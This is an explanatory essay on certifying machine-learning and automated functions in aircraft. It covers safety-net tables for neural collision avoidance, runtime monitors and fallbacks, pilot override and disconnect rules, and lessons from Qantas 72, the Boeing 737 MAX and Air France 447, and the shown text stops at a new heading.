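
For some functions, developers can find every mistake in advance, so the system does not need to detect mistakes in flight. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, an August 2026 study from the German Aerospace Center, applies this idea to collision avoidance. ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system, selects its advice from a very large table of situations. Even a reduced version would need at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while recent models of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes.

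A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. The researchers compared the network's answer with the correct one for every entry and, wherever the two differed, saved the correct answer in a smaller table called the "safety net". In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

| | Turn advice | Climb and descent advice |
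|---|---|---|
| Situations in the full table | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Each answer took less than 0.1 milliseconds to compute on a workstation, and the system needs only one per second. The software never has to detect an error and recover from it, so the timing condition for a switch does not apply.

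The study claims that the combined system is always correct, and that even the worst network remains certifiable because the safety net corrects all its errors. Both claims hold only for the situations listed in the table. For situations between entries, the software uses the nearest entry, whereas the original tables are interpolated. The turn-advice table has 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft, averaging 9 degrees apart, so the true bearing can differ by several degrees from the one the software uses. An earlier study by Damour and others proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and for the moment of closest approach.

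The tables are also simplified. The turn-advice version assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that a full version for drones would have about 1.2 billion situations in each part, compared with 53,792 in theirs. The safety net also copies any bad advice in the reference table.

In the listed situations, a poor network therefore increases the memory needed but does not reduce safety. If the network were always wrong, the safety net would have to be as large as the original table, and there would be no point in using a network. The method also needs a complete table of right answers, which a camera function does not have. Even a picture of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions.

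### Needless switching and dangerous fallbacks

A cautious monitor can make a system safe but nearly useless. Bansal and colleagues measured this effect with simulated road vehicles. They started from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program detects obstacles with lidar (laser ranging) and stops the vehicle if the learned driving system has missed one. The program cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may also brake for a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely.

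In Synergistic Simplex, the safety program also receives the lane boundaries that the learned system has detected. It brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle without braking for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. The researchers made the learned system miss an obstacle and ran each test ten times.

| | Obstacle in the vehicle's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
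|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | Finished all 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions; finished none | Finished 1 run |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions; finished none | Finished 7 runs |

With either safety design, the vehicle never finished a run when an obstacle was in its lane, partly because the researchers ended each run when the vehicle stopped. In a separate simulator, they passed the missed obstacle's position back to the planning software so it could choose another route. The vehicle then finished 29 of 39 runs.

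The improvement comes from letting a trusted program use an untrusted output, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other. The guarantee covers only missed obstacles, and the proof also assumes that obstacles are stationary and sensors work.

If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than the older Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error causes an accident 50% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 80% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety program 50% of the time. The paper's formulas then give an accident probability of 50% for Perception Simplex, 70% for Synergistic Simplex and 90% for the learned system alone.

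An aviation authority would probably object to this definition of independence. In the experiment, the lane and obstacle outputs came from the same learned system and the same sensors. Neither output fed into the other, but glare or a gap in the training data could cause errors in both. If a level A monitor relied on the lane output, an error in that output could disable the monitor, so the AI might need to meet level A as well.

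Intervening later can also reduce needless switching. To avoid disrupting the mission, Auto GCAS manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations*. This leaves less room for error in its prediction of the escape path.

The fallback can itself be dangerous. An aircraft that halts on a runway may be in the path of another one, which explains why Cofer's system had to limit unnecessary stops. Holding heading and altitude is safe over flat country but not in front of a mountain. Climbing away from a bad approach is normally safe, but it becomes more demanding close to the ground. Some airliners therefore have automatic systems for landing in very poor visibility that can complete the landing after a single failure below a set height. A designer has to check the fallback from every situation in which the monitor might trigger it, including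 situations that the AI component's mistakes have created.

### Does a trusted monitor make the model's quality unimportant?

The goal Cofer described for ASTM F3269 comes close to assuming this. If the monitor and fallback keep the aircraft safe, a developer should be able to replace the network at will. A simple calculation shows when that would be true.

Suppose a network makes λ dangerous errors per hour and the monitor misses a fraction m of them. The monitor also switches needlessly n times an hour, and each use of the fallback has a probability f of ending in catastrophe. If every missed error is catastrophic, the rate of catastrophe per hour is:

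λm + [λ(1 − m) + n] × f

The following hypothetical cases all assume that one use of the fallback in 10,000 ends in catastrophe.

| Case | λ | m | n | Catastrophes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Better network | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Original network, perfect monitor | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Better network, fewer needless switches | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

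Even with a perfect monitor, the original network exceeds the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures by a factor of ten, because each of its errors sends the aircraft to an imperfect fallback. Improving the network alone helps little if the monitor keeps switching to the fallback unnecessarily. The network's quality would be irrelevant only if the monitor caught every error and the fallback never caused harm.

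The calculation also assumes that the monitor misses errors at the same rate in all conditions, which would be wrong if low sun misled both the network and a vision-based monitor.

Under the rule on latent failures, if a broken monitor could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the probability of catastrophe with the monitor broken must still be about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less. If the authority counts the network's wrong outputs as failures, a network with a dangerous error rate of 10⁻⁴ would not meet this limit, however good the monitor was when it worked. Testing the monitor before every flight would avoid this problem if the test could reveal all such faults.

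Monitors contain mistakes too. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to turn short descriptions of monitors into code for experimental drones and rovers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that proves whether the code matches the description. The checker uncovered several errors in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and a function that returned 1 where it should have returned 0. Copilot's developers have corrected them. The checker cannot show that the description itself is right, so a rule to brake at 3.8 metres could pass and still act too late when the aircraft pointed 20 degrees off.

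EASA does not let an applicant rely on the monitor alone. Issue 02 has a chapter on safety risk mitigation, its term for extra protection when an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or for explaining the AI's behaviour. The main example is a monitor that disables the AI system and hands over to a traditional backup. The user may also be able to switch off an AI function if its wrong outputs are distracting.

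Such protection is more likely to be necessary if the AI has more authority or a more critical function, and the applicant should also consider any service experience. It can make up only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, so the applicant must still complete the safety assessment and the security work. The safety assessment must also cover the monitor and backup, including their independence from the AI component if necessary. *AI/ML Assurance*, a set of NASA slides by Brat, Ellis and Brandt, takes a similar approach. It says developers should understand the learned component, enforce safe limits with rigorously assured monitors, and then argue for the safety of the whole system, including its plans for failure.

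The hardest cases are perception tasks for which no instrument supplies the right answer. Cofer asked whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. A taxiing aircraft can check the network's output against satellite navigation and a painted line. A system that has to recognise a small drone or a vehicle on the runway may have no such reference, and then, as Bloomfield and Rushby warn, the guard may itself need machine learning.

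One solution is to give the monitor a simpler task. The lidar program that Bansal and colleagues use detects objects without identifying them. It is guaranteed to detect anything whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, it would be guaranteed to detect a half-metre object only within 20 metres. A road vehicle can work within that limit by driving slowly enough to stop in 20 metres. But an aircraft approaching at 65 metres per second covers that distance in about 0.3 seconds, less than a third of the time the taxiing monitor in the earlier example took to detect a problem.

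## What must a pilot be able to override?

Pilots of a large aeroplane must be able to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrust (automatic engine power) quickly, and to override either one by forcing the controls, without creating a hazard. For other cockpit equipment, the rules require only that the crew can intervene in a way that suits the task. EASA expects more when an AI system makes decisions or acts by itself. But no rule lets the pilot overrule every automatic function, and on many airliners the flight control computers limit what the pilot can command.

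### Disconnecting the autopilot

Paragraph 25.1329 covers the autopilot and autothrust. The disconnect button was originally meant to stop the autopilot from interfering with the pilots' control of the aeroplane, according to an earlier version of the rule reproduced in the FAA's *Sec. 25.1329 Automatic pilot system* (2022).

The current US regulation, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires quick disengagement controls for each pilot, on both control wheels for the autopilot and on the thrust levers for the autothrust. Each pilot must be able to reach them while holding the wheel and the levers. Under FAA guidance in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a pilot should also be able to find the autopilot button without looking and press it without shifting grip or accidentally moving the wheel.

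The disengage button can fail, so the applicant must assess, under 25.1309, what would happen if the system stayed engaged after the pilot commanded it to disengage. If the result could be catastrophic, no single failure may cause it, so one button with one wire is not enough. The FAA accepts several other ways to disengage the system, such as moving the engagement switch to "off" or using the trim switch on the control wheel, but not pulling a circuit breaker. It expects the applicant to consider whether the alternative is independent of the main button and whether it could have failed unnoticed.

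A designer could easily make the off switch for an AI component depend on the computer that runs its neural network, for example by having the switch send that computer a software message. If the computer froze, the pilot would need the off switch, but it wouldn't work. A switch that cuts off the network's output outside that computer avoids this common-cause failure.

### Alerting the crew

Each pilot must receive a visual and audible warning, distinct from every other cockpit warning, when the autopilot disengages, but a caution is enough for the autothrust. The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) defines warnings and cautions by urgency.

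| Alert | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not necessarily at once | Possibly, afterwards | Any except red or green |

A lost autopilot deserves a warning because somebody has to start flying by hand at once.

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses. The design must also prevent unnecessary alerts. A monitor that raised three or four false alarms an hour, like the one in the taxiing example, would make this difficult. If the alerting system fails and its alert distracts the crew, they must be able to suppress the attention-getting part of that alert. The control for this must not be so convenient that pilots use it out of habit, and the cockpit must show clearly that they have suppressed an alert.

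Paragraph 25.1329 also requires the cockpit to show the autopilot's current mode and any change of mode. The position of a selector switch does not meet this requirement because it shows what the pilot asked for, which may differ from what the system is doing.

### Overpowering the autopilot

A pilot dodging another aircraft may pull on the controls before thinking of the disconnect button. FAA guidance calls this an override, meaning an action intended to prevent, oppose or alter what the system is doing "without first disengaging" it. Under 25.1329, an override must not create a potential hazard.

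One way to comply is to make the autopilot disconnect when the pilot applies significant force to the control column or wheel. The FAA has found a threshold of 25 pounds (about 110 newtons) suitable on some aircraft, except during approach. The threshold should be high enough that a pilot who bumps the column while getting into the seat does not disconnect the autopilot.

If the autopilot stays engaged while the pilot overrides it, it may trim the aircraft against the pilot's input. For example, if the pilot pushes the nose down while the autopilot is commanding a climb, the elevators respond to the pilot, but the autopilot slowly moves the whole horizontal tail to raise the nose. The pilot has to push harder and harder, and when the pilot lets go, the nose rises sharply.

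In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes the aeroplane climb away from the runway. The crew pushed the control column forward to continue the landing, but in that mode this did not disconnect the autopilot, which trimmed the tail almost fully nose-up. The aeroplane climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The crew had a disconnect button and enough strength to move the controls, but they did not understand what the autopilot was doing.

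The guidance now lists automatic trim that opposes the pilot as an example of something that must not create a hazard. For autothrust, the pilot should be able to move the thrust levers with one hand. The corresponding rule for large helicopters, the eCFR's *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot.

### Intervening in other cockpit systems

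Most AI tools will not be autopilots, so the more general paragraph 25.1302 will apply. The American text, in the eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, is nearly identical to the European one described earlier. Both require that the crew be able to intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task".

Under EASA's means of compliance for automated systems, the crew should be able to intervene manually in any function, as conditions require, or return to manual control. Displays should show what the system is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. The applicant also has to explain how it identified all the functions and conditions in which the crew might need to intervene. This is harder for a trained model, because its developers may not know all the situations in which it goes wrong.

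The same paragraph requires equipment to help the crew manage their own errors, as far as practicable. EASA accepts any of these approaches, in a general order of preference:

- the crew can detect the error or recover from it;
- the effects are obvious, and the aeroplane can still fly and land safely;
- switch guards, confirmations or the system's own logic discourage the error or prevent its effects.

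Preferring recovery over prevention protects the crew's ability to act. EASA gives the example of an engine shutdown control with so many guards that the crew could not use it reliably in the available time. It also warns that pilots find ways around protections that become a nuisance. An AI tool that questioned every instruction could therefore become unsafe even if most of its questions were sensible.

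### EASA's additional demands for AI

At Level 2, an AI system takes decisions or actions automatically, but under EASA's approach the user must be able to intervene in every one. mefby, summarising Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, writes that the human keeps full control and can override the system at any moment. A pilot cannot approve ten control movements a second, so for a fast function the requirement makes sense only if it means that the pilot can stop the function or replace its output at any time, as with an autopilot.

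Issue 02 adds objectives for handling mistakes by the user and failures of the system.

| Objectives | What the applicant should design the system to do |
|---|---|
| HF-26 and HF-27 | Make errors less likely, including confusion over whether the AI or the user is responsible for a task |
| HF-28 | Tolerate the user's errors |
| HF-29 and HF-30 | Provide opportunities to detect an error, and inform the user of it |
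| HF-31 | Diagnose a failure and present the relevant information |
| HF-32 and HF-33 | Propose a solution and help the user to carry it out |
| HF-34 | Inform the user that logs of failures are available for later analysis |

EASA expects AI to change the mistakes people make. A pilot may leave out a task, believing the AI system is doing it, or act on a wrong output that looks relevant. Accidental approvals will also matter more, because users will spend more time acknowledging outputs and approving actions.

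The failure objectives have a weakness, because a network that is wrong with high confidence cannot diagnose its own failure. An independent monitor would have to do this. Under HF-33, the AI system would also propose a repair and carry it out once the user confirms. That is reasonable when a sensor has failed and the software still works, but a pilot should not have to rely on a faulty model to fix itself.

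Issue 02 is more specific about systems that pilots operate by speech. If noise or stress makes speech recognition unreliable, muting the system is "neither sufficient nor acceptable", and the pilot needs another way to communicate with it, such as a screen or cursor control. Otherwise, the failure that made an override necessary could also prevent the system from receiving it.

These objectives are guidance. NPA 2025-07 would formalise them as part of EASA's response to the AI Act and its human oversight duty in Article 14. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific directors, EASA says placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

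### The FAA classifies the task

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) connects human control to individual tasks instead of classifying the aircraft as a whole, and it proposes four categories.

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
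| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

A pilot must be able to take over a supervised task or otherwise counter the automation's errors. The pilot has no means of performing an autonomous task, so the automation must respond appropriately in every possible operating condition. One aircraft can have tasks in all four categories.

The framework rejects the words "teaming" and "assistant", which EASA and many manufacturers use, because they can mislead pilots about what a system can do. The wording may affect overrides, because a pilot who thinks of a tool as a colleague might expect it to notice that the situation has changed.

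### Overriding a tool that prepares for landing

Suppose an AI tool prepares an airliner for landing under the pilot's supervision. It extends the flaps and landing gear and lowers the autothrust's target speed. On one approach, the flaps stop halfway. The aeroplane now has to fly faster than usual, but the tool sets the target speed for fully extended flaps.

To correct this, the pilot needs awareness, authority, time, a reachable control and a usable fallback.

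| The pilot needs | A design that provides it | A design that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The display shows the actual flap position and the new target speed | The display shows only "landing configuration set" |
| Authority | The pilot's speed replaces the tool's and stays in force | The tool restores its own speed a few seconds later |
| Time | The tool changes the speed early enough for the pilot to correct it | The tool changes the speed close to the ground |
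| A reachable control | The pilot can turn a speed knob or push the thrust levers | The pilot has to search through a menu |
| A usable fallback | The pilot can finish the approach by hand from the current settings | Switching off the tool erases the approach settings |

Suppose an aeroplane is flying at 160 knots, loses one knot per second and must not fall below 140, so the pilot has 20 seconds to correct its speed. If it takes 10 seconds to notice the problem, 5 to decide what to do, 1 to push the levers and 6 for the engines to respond, the correction comes 2 seconds too late. An alert that cut the time to notice from 10 seconds to 3 would leave 5 seconds to spare, while a better override control would save at most 1 second.

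A pilot who pushes the levers may also have to correct the target speed or disconnect the autothrust. The FAA guidance allows the autothrust to stay engaged during an override, so it might otherwise reduce power again to reach the wrong speed once the pilot lets go.

Switching off the tool does not undo what it has already done. If it has extended the flaps too early, retracting them at low speed could make the aeroplane stall. The pilot needs to be able to stop the sequence and leave the aeroplane as it is, as well as reverse individual steps. When a step cannot be reversed safely, the tool should require the pilot's confirmation before taking it. EASA's guidance on 25.1302 recommends guards or confirmations for irreversible errors with safety implications. But designers should keep confirmation requests rare, because a pilot who confirms twenty harmless steps on every flight may confirm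 a dangerous one out of habit.

### When automation limits the pilot

On a fly-by-wire aeroplane, computers translate the pilot's movements into commands for the control surfaces. They can also provide flight envelope protection, which keeps the aeroplane within limits such as a maximum angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Beyond a certain angle, the wing stalls and loses lift.

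On Airbus fly-by-wire airliners in normal operation, the pilot cannot exceed the flight-envelope limits, however hard they pull. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. Authorities have approved both designs.

The intervention requirement does not settle which is better. EASA's guidance on 25.1302 classes fly-by-wire as an "automatic system", which needs little or no human interaction, and leaves it to other parts of CS-25. The FAA has used special conditions for envelope protection, which in substance require that a limit take effect smoothly, leave the pilot room to manoeuvre, and not tighten so much after a failure that the pilot can no longer manoeuvre safely. Paragraph 25.1329 requires one form of protection by prohibiting the autopilot and autothrust from flying the aeroplane towards an unsafe speed.

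Qantas flight 72, from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, showed the danger of a limit that the pilot cannot exceed. One of the three units supplying air data to the Airbus A330's computers began to send false spikes in the angle of attack. The computers compared the readings from all three units and, when they detected a spike, used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A second spike arrived just as that period ended, and the computers used it as a valid reading. They pushed the nose down in response to a stall that did not exist.

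The autopilot was already off, so the disconnect button could not have helped. When the captain pulled back on the sidestick, the aeroplane did not respond at first. It then began to recover, but a weaker upset followed less than three minutes later. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

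The accident is strong evidence that a protection is only as reliable as its data, but weaker evidence for giving the pilot an override. The false command lasted less than two seconds, and people without seat belts hit the ceiling almost immediately. Few pilots could have recognised the false protection and cancelled it in that time. Airbus fixed the problem by changing how the computers processed the data.

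The investigators knew of no other such event in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. That gives a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, though this is only a rough estimate because it rests on a single event. The rate is within the 10⁻⁷ guideline for a hazardous failure condition but well above the 10⁻⁹ guideline for a catastrophic one.

### When automation acts for the pilot

Auto GCAS, the US Air Force's ground collision avoidance system, continuously predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the pilot waits too long to recover, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

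The Air Force began to use Auto GCAS on F-16 fighters in 2014 and had credited it with saving more than ten pilots by the early 2020s. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived towards the ground faster than sound. The system began to pull the aircraft out of the dive before the student regained consciousness and took over.

A system that waited for consent would have failed, because an unconscious pilot cannot approve a manoeuvre. But the pilot can cancel an Auto GCAS recovery by holding a switch on the control stick. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede the pilot" above preventing collisions, which is why the system intervenes so late.

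### Who should have final authority?

The best argument for pilot override is that designers cannot foresee everything. The FAA framework credits pilots with handling failures and conditions that neither the designer nor the operator anticipated. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a dive over the Pacific by pulling about 5 g, twice the load the aeroplane was designed to operate at. It was badly damaged but landed safely. A strict limit of 2.5 g might have made the recovery impossible, although envelope protection might also have prevented the dive.

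Protection, on the other hand, works within fractions of a second and does not depend on the pilot being calm, well informed or even conscious. It also lets the pilot demand the aeroplane's maximum performance. When an Airbus A320 lost nearly all thrust and ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, American investigators found that protection had let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, but that the software had also weakened his nose-up commands just before touchdown.

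A simple calculation can show when an override improves safety. Suppose that once in a million flight hours, a pilot makes a dangerous mistake that the protection would correct. If pilots wrongly cancel 10% of those corrections, an override adds 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. Suppose also that pilots cancel half of all false interventions in time. If false interventions occur at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the override prevents only 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents, so the aeroplane is safer without it. If they occur at 4 × 10⁻⁷, it prevents 2 × 10⁻⁷ and is worth having. (All these figures are hypothetical, and every uncorrected mistake or false intervention counts as one accident.)

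Whether a pilot should be able to override a protection depends on how often the protection is wrong and whether the pilot has time to cancel it. An AI component that interprets camera images will probably make more errors than a conventional limit based on several well-understood sensors, so there is less reason to give it final authority. But an override would help little if the component could cause harm as quickly as the computers did on Qantas 72. In that case, the designer has to limit what the component can command.

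An AI protection that the pilot cannot cancel would be hard to certify under current rules. If its failure alone could be catastrophic, it would need development assurance level A, which EASA does not accept for AI. Any such protection would also fall outside EASA's description of Level 2, and NPA 2025-07 does not cover Level 3. The FAA framework has a category for tasks that the pilot cannot perform, but the framework does not relax 25.1309, and the applicant would still have to agree with the FAA on a method of showing compliance.

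## Can the pilot be counted on as the backup?

A pilot is a credible backup when the failure is obvious, there is time to act, and the pilot has practised the right action. Certification rules let a manufacturer rely on such a response. But by assuming that the pilot will respond correctly, a manufacturer can also rate a catastrophic failure as "major", and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe then no longer applies to it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed.

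### How a safety assessment counts on the crew

The analyst takes crew action into account when rating the severity of a failure. Suppose a fault pushes the nose down. If the pilot notices and pulls up, the fault adds work and reduces the safety margin, so the failure condition is major. If nobody reacts, the aeroplane hits the ground. The analyst rates the outcome after the expected response, and a major rating allows a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 10⁻⁹.

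The applicant has to justify the response it expects from the pilot. The version of 25.1309 that applied to the 737 MAX required the analysis to consider the crew's warnings, the corrective action and the means of detecting the fault. Paragraph 25.672 requires that pilots be able to initially counter a failed automatic control system without exceptional skill or strength. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, describes crew procedures as a technique for use after the crew detects a failure, so the design gets no credit for the pilot as a backup if the pilot gets no sign of the failure.

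The assessment generally doesn't assign the pilot a failure rate. A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for calculating the probability of human error with a particular design. Once analysts accept the response expected of the pilot, they rate severity as if that response were certain.

Flight tests of autopilot faults allow for a delay in the pilot's response. The test pilot knows that a fault is coming, so engineers decide when an ordinary pilot would recognise it from the aeroplane's motion, the control forces or a warning. From that point the test pilot waits before acting, usually for three seconds in cruise and one second on approach. If a fault rolled the aeroplane by 5 degrees per second and the pilot recognised it after one second, recovery in cruise would begin at a bank of 20 degrees, compared with 50 degrees if the pilot took ten seconds in all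 to respond.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The system involved in both crashes was conventional software with no machine learning. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which countered this by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. The aeroplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

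Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds after they released the switches. They could stop it for good with two cutout switches, which blocked the electric and autopilot trim commands to the motor that moved the tail.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and found that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the tail as far as it could. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, pull on the column, trim the aeroplane again at once and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway tail. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

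Boeing tested the rating by moving the tail in a simulator at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause these effects. Such a reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. In 2016, Boeing revised MCAS for low-speed flight and pilots evaluated it again in a simulator, but the rating stayed the same.

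A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that Boeing had assumed a response within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS moved the tail for about ten seconds at a time, so a four-second response would have interrupted the first movement less than halfway through.

Three crews met the failure in service.

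| | Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error between the two sensors | About 20 degrees | About 20 degrees | About 59 degrees |
| First unwanted movement | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Crew's response | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Used the cutout switches after the second movement, but later apparently reversed them |
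| Outcome | Landed safely | All 189 people on board died | All 157 people on board died |

The Ethiopian crew moved the correct switches to cutout, but the aeroplane was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

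None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, a gap that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The crews had to pick out one urgent problem among several alarms, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The pilots were the only backup for a single sensor, which was not apparent from the "major" rating. Suppose unwanted activations occurred at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the guideline rate for a major failure condition.

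| Share of crews who fail to cope | Crashes per flight hour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 in 3, as in the three flights | About 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

Three flights are too few to establish a failure rate, and no simulator test could demonstrate the required rate. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one crew in 10,000 would fail would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. In an analysis after the Lion Air crash, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope and still predicted about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet.

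### What changed after the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Two asked it to have Boeing and every other manufacturer of large US-certified aeroplanes reassess failures for which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. Manufacturers would consider every alert that might accompany the failure and change designs, procedures or training where necessary. A third asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. The other four asked it to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, build these methods into its rules, set standards for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action, and require such displays.

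Boeing redesigned MCAS before the aeroplane returned to service. The new version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilot can counter with the column. Safety after a false reading from one sensor therefore no longer depends on the pilot diagnosing the fault.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to tell the FAA about the functions and failure modes of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA's *N 8110.120* reproduces related duties. Applicants must disclose new findings or design changes that would materially alter their earlier disclosures, and the FAA must reassess such systems at several milestones. These duties address the way MCAS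 grew during development and would apply equally to an AI component that steers the aeroplane.

The Act also limits the FAA's power to delegate work on critical design features to manufacturers before it has reviewed the assumptions about pilots. It calls for realistic response times backed by tests, analysis or another technical method, and for cockpit alerts that help the crew set priorities. (Congress later exempted the last two MAX models from the alerting requirement, subject to other safety improvements.)

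The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) has taken up the same questions. Its 2023 report (GAMA, 2023) made 15 recommendations on topics that included response times and the choice of representative pilots. *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (GAMA, 2025) gives further guidance on that choice. The choice matters because a company test pilot who knows how a system works is likely to recognise its failure sooner than an airline pilot who has never heard of it.

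### Air France 447 and the sudden handover

MCAS acted when the pilots did not want it to, but automation can also cause trouble by stopping. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls lost their normal stall protection. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

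The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aeroplane climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aeroplane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The captain came back after about a minute and a half and could not work out what was happening. French investigators concluded that the series of failure messages had not helped the crew identify the blocked probes or find the right procedure. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the computers then rejected the angle-of-attack readings. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to bring the stall back.

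Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and kept control, so the expected response was possible, but Air France 447 shows that an analyst cannot treat it as certain. The ice that disabled the automation also removed information the pilots needed to fly without it. An AI component could create the same problem if it handed back control at the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), because poor visibility or failing sensors can also make the task harder for a pilot.

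### Startle, over-reliance and lost skills

Surprise alone can make pilots perform worse. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, 20 airline pilots had more trouble following the stall recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. A flight test with an alert test pilot does not reproduce this effect, even if the pilot counts to three before responding.

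Pilots may also believe automation that is wrong. In a 1990s simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed more than half of the events that the automation failed to report. When it falsely reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down, although other instruments showed nothing wrong. Pilots would probably trust a trained model that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 more than the equipment in that study, and they would have very little practice at catching the remaining error.

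The evidence suggests that pilots retain more manual flying skill than is often claimed. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aeroplane by hand. They had more difficulty keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. A fallback that requires only steady hand-flying is therefore more credible than one that requires the pilot to reconstruct information the automation had been tracking.

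SafeTEAM's *Human machine collaboration in Drones Risk Assessment* describes simulator trials in which several airline pilots used a digital assistant during the approach to landing. The researchers report a safety benefit, especially in getting pilots to abandon the approach when the rules require it. This is some evidence that the assistant can serve as a check on the pilot. To show that pilots can catch the assistant's errors, an applicant would have to give them wrong advice and count how many reject it.

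### One pilot in the cockpit

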